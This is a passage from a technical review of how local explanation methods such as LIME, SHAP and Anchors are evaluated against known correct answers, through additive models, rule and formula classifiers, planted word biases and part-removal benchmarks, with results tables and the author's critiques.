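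The term x₂x₃ shows why joint terms are hard for LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer turn off LIME's bins and multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to get its contribution. Suppose both features are 1 and the copies are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The term's true contribution is 1. If all copies have equal weight, both coefficients are 0, as they were for the classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present. If only copies very close to the input have any weight, both coefficients are 1 and the contributions add up to 2.

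### Curves and zero points on real data

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real datasets. Some were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves fitted to the data, and others were sums of small neural networks. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the explanations and the true contributions, where 0 is perfect.

| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
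|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston (house prices) | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (credit) | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

Joint terms can't explain most of LIME's error on the Boston and COMPAS data. The overlap figures were 0.98 and 0.97, so nearly every term had a single feature. The GAM and the neural network for each dataset also grouped the features the same way. Yet LIME's error was about four times as large on the GAM as on the neural network for Boston, and more than twelve times as large for COMPAS. The difference must come from the shapes of the terms or from their zero points.

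Zero points matter because of how the test converts the scores. Suppose a term is x + 5 and x is 1, so its true contribution is 6. LIME can find the slope of 1 exactly, but the 5 goes into the surrogate's constant, so the test counts the feature's contribution as only 1. SHAP would have a similar problem, since it reports a term minus its average, but Carmichael and Scheirer add the term's true average back to SHAP's score. For a term with one feature, the corrected score equals the true contribution by definition. SHAP's near-perfect results therefore confirm that the program calculates Shapley values accurately, but they overstate its lead over LIME, whose scores are not corrected.

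However, LIME misses some curves. One feature in the Boston data is derived from the share of Black residents in a town. On the neural network, LIME estimated this feature's average contribution about right, but not how the contribution changed from town to town. Its typical error was three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, while SHAP's was 0.13 times that range. A different zero point wouldn't change the curve's shape, so it can't explain this failure.

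### Classifiers built from rules and formulas

A tester can also write the classifier by hand. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2020) generates synthetic classifiers built so that the reason for each decision is known. If the classifier is made of rules, a tester can score a rule explanation directly by comparing its conditions with those of the rule that produced the decision.

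Comparing anchors with a classifier's known conditions also needs some care, because a valid anchor can omit one of those conditions. Suppose a classifier approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 50,000 and their debt is below 10,000, and 97% of applicants at every income level have debts below 10,000. The rule "income above 50,000" then has a precision of 0.97, so it is a valid anchor even though it omits the debt condition.

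According to Carmichael and Scheirer, Guidotti uses the classifier's gradients as the correct scores for tables of numbers. They object that a feature can have a negative gradient but a positive contribution. Gradients are the non-linear counterpart of a linear model's weights, and they are just as unsuitable as correct answers for methods that report contributions.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object instead that hand-written classifiers can only test methods that infer importance from inputs and outputs. This doesn't matter for testing LIME and Anchors, which both work that way. It matters more that these tests assume a method makes similar mistakes on hand-written rules and on the functions that models learn from data.

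Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, came closer to learned functions by training neural networks on data generated from formulas. In their loan example, an applicant with a job gets the score

8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4

where x₁ stands for job history, x₂ for credit score and x₃ for debt relative to income. The lender accepts applicants with a score of at least 32. The contributions could be read off this formula, but Amiri and colleagues instead fitted a linear model to the nearest rows of the true data, using the same regression as LIME, and took its coefficients as the correct explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that this assumes LIME is right. At best, the test checks whether LIME's altered copies lead to the same fit as real data would.

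LIME still did badly. On the loan data, its average score was 0.179 for putting all three features in the correct order and 0.32 for getting the second feature right. If these figures are shares of the explanations, LIME did about as well as a random order, which would score 0.167 and 0.33. But LIME used only 25 samples for each explanation, so few that its coefficients vary widely between runs. The results for the other two datasets are hard to interpret because one of the scores is 2.88, and a share cannot exceed 1.

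Moustafa's 2025 doctoral project, *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, tests both LIME and Anchors on synthetic tables with 48 features. Each row's label follows one of several known relationships, such as a straight line in two features or a sphere in five. Moustafa scores each explanation on how many of the row's true features it names, how many wrong ones it adds and whether the order is right. Moustafa reports that LIME and Anchors differ on these measures but gives no scores.

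In these tests, the known answers describe the data, not the trained model. Moustafa chose 11 datasets to cover the full range of prediction difficulty for a model such as a random forest. On the hardest ones, the forest probably fails to capture some of the relationships in the data, so a correct explanation of the forest could receive a lower score. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, accepts synthetic data as a test of faithfulness if the data encode exactly one rationale. That condition is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses that rationale.

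### Planting a bias in a trained model

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) used reviews of films, phones and books to try to make sure that a trained model had learned a known reason for its predictions.

1. They picked two words at random and found all training reviews that contained both.
2. They gave all these reviews the same label, whichever of the two labels was less common among them.
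3. They trained a classifier on the altered data.
4. They checked on unseen reviews containing both words that the classifier's predictions agreed with the planted rule at least 90% of the time. The average was 95%.
5. They explained predictions for test reviews whose label the rule had reversed, and measured how many of the two planted words were among the top one to five words of the explanation.

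They compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy method that removes the words whose absence changes the output most. On logistic regressions, the three methods did not differ significantly. On decision trees, LIME and SHAP did better than the greedy method. On random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the greedy method was usually the best or among the best. So LIME's advantage over greedy removal in the first experiment on book and DVD reviews, which used only readable models, did not hold for these black-box models.

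Sippy and colleagues found this surprising, because the planted rule depends on an interaction between two words and greedy removal ignores interactions. But a rule that needs both words is easy for this method, since removing either word undoes the rule. Greedy removal has more trouble when either word alone is enough, as in the three-word model with a constant of −1. The result may therefore depend on the type of rule, and Sippy and colleagues warn that their rules may suit the greedy method. They didn't test Anchors, although an anchor can express a rule that requires two words.

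The main assumption is that the classifier uses the planted words. If another word always occurs with a planted one, the classifier may use that word instead, and a faithful explanation would score lower. To reduce this risk, Sippy and colleagues average over five random choices of planted words for each dataset and type of model. They calculate that if two methods each pick one of two perfectly correlated words at random, the chance that the same method is unlucky every time falls to 1/4ⁿ after n choices of planted words.

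Averaging makes the comparison between two methods that guess fairer, but it can't show which method is faithful. Suppose every planted word has a perfect copy and the classifier uses the copy half the time. A method that always picks the word the classifier uses would find the planted word half the time, and so would a method that picks between the two at random. More repetitions would not help tell these methods apart. In the actual data, the highest correlation between two words was only 0.62. Sippy and colleagues could also check the logistic regressions and decision trees directly, and the most important words in those models were always the planted ones. They could not check the black boxes this way.

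### Removing a part and measuring the change

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that derives the known answer from the trained model. It defines the importance of a part of the input as the model's output on the full input minus its output with that part removed. This answer is well defined even if the model predicts badly, as one of their models did.

They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird pictures made up of six parts, including a beak, wings and a tail. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an image of an unfamiliar kind. The researchers turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then turned the silhouettes into time series by following each outline and recording its distance from the centre. For tables, they trained a neural network to predict whether

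0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

is greater than 0.6, where each feature lies between 0 and 1. They tested nine methods in all, without Anchors, and applied six of them to the table.

| Method | Similarity (1 is perfect) | Divergence (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 |
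| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

Similarity takes the smaller of the true score and the method's score for each feature and adds these up. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises steeply when a method gives almost no importance to a feature that matters. LIME came last on both measures. LORE came second. It derives rules from altered copies of the input, which makes it the method in the table most similar to Anchors.

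The ranking depends heavily on what "removing" a feature of a table means. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divided each feature's range into 100 steps and lowered the feature by one step, or 0.01. This changes the output by almost exactly a hundredth of the slope, so this definition makes the gradient method nearly perfect. In their experiment, LIME and KernelSHAP instead replaced features with zero, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measured from a baseline of zero.

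The difference can be large. For an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.2, the sum is 0.616 and the correct label is positive.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from zero | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| Share of the total | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Change when lowered by 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 | 0.0019 |
| Share of the total | 1% | 66% | 33% |

The first feature gets almost no importance from the small step because the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1. But setting it to zero would lower the sum to 0.116 and reverse the label. A method that reported the contributions from zero perfectly would have a similarity of only 0.20 here. (The network's output is a probability and not this sum, but the shares for the small step stay nearly the same as long as the probability rises smoothly with the sum.)

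LIME's last place is therefore weak evidence that it describes the network badly. It scored lower than the three other methods with a baseline of zero, but the gap is small compared with the variation between inputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call their answer key the first for tabular data that is both faithful and specific to each input. That claim is hard to accept because Carmichael and Scheirer had published true contributions five years earlier that also came from the model and changed with the input.

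On the images, LIME had the lowest similarity of six methods, at 0.293, but the best scores on the other two measures. One of these measured how well each method distinguished important regions from unimportant ones. LIME scored 0.932, and guessing would score 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME first dividing the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background. On the time series, LIME came second of five methods on all three measures, behind RISE, which masks random stretches of the series and records how the output changes.

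Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that methods which alter the input are well suited to time series. However, some of RISE's lead may come from its similarity to the answer key, since both hide part of the input and measure the change. Gradient methods had the highest similarity on images, which suggests that this advantage is limited. Removing one part at a time, like the deletion test, also gives parts almost no importance when any one of them would be enough for the prediction.

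### Language models with planted weights

A developer could also create a test with a known answer for a language model, for example by training it to choose between flats using fixed weights on rent, size and distance from work. Comparing explanations with those weights would assume that the model had adopted them, as tests with a planted bias also assume. But a model can make most of the intended choices while giving one attribute too much weight or ignoring one that rarely decides between two flats.

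The developer could test this assumption by fitting a logistic regression to the model's choices between many new pairs of flats. If the regression predicted those choices well, its weights would be a better answer key than the planned ones, because they would come from the model's behaviour. If it predicted them poorly, neither set of weights could serve as the correct explanation, because no fixed weights would describe the model.
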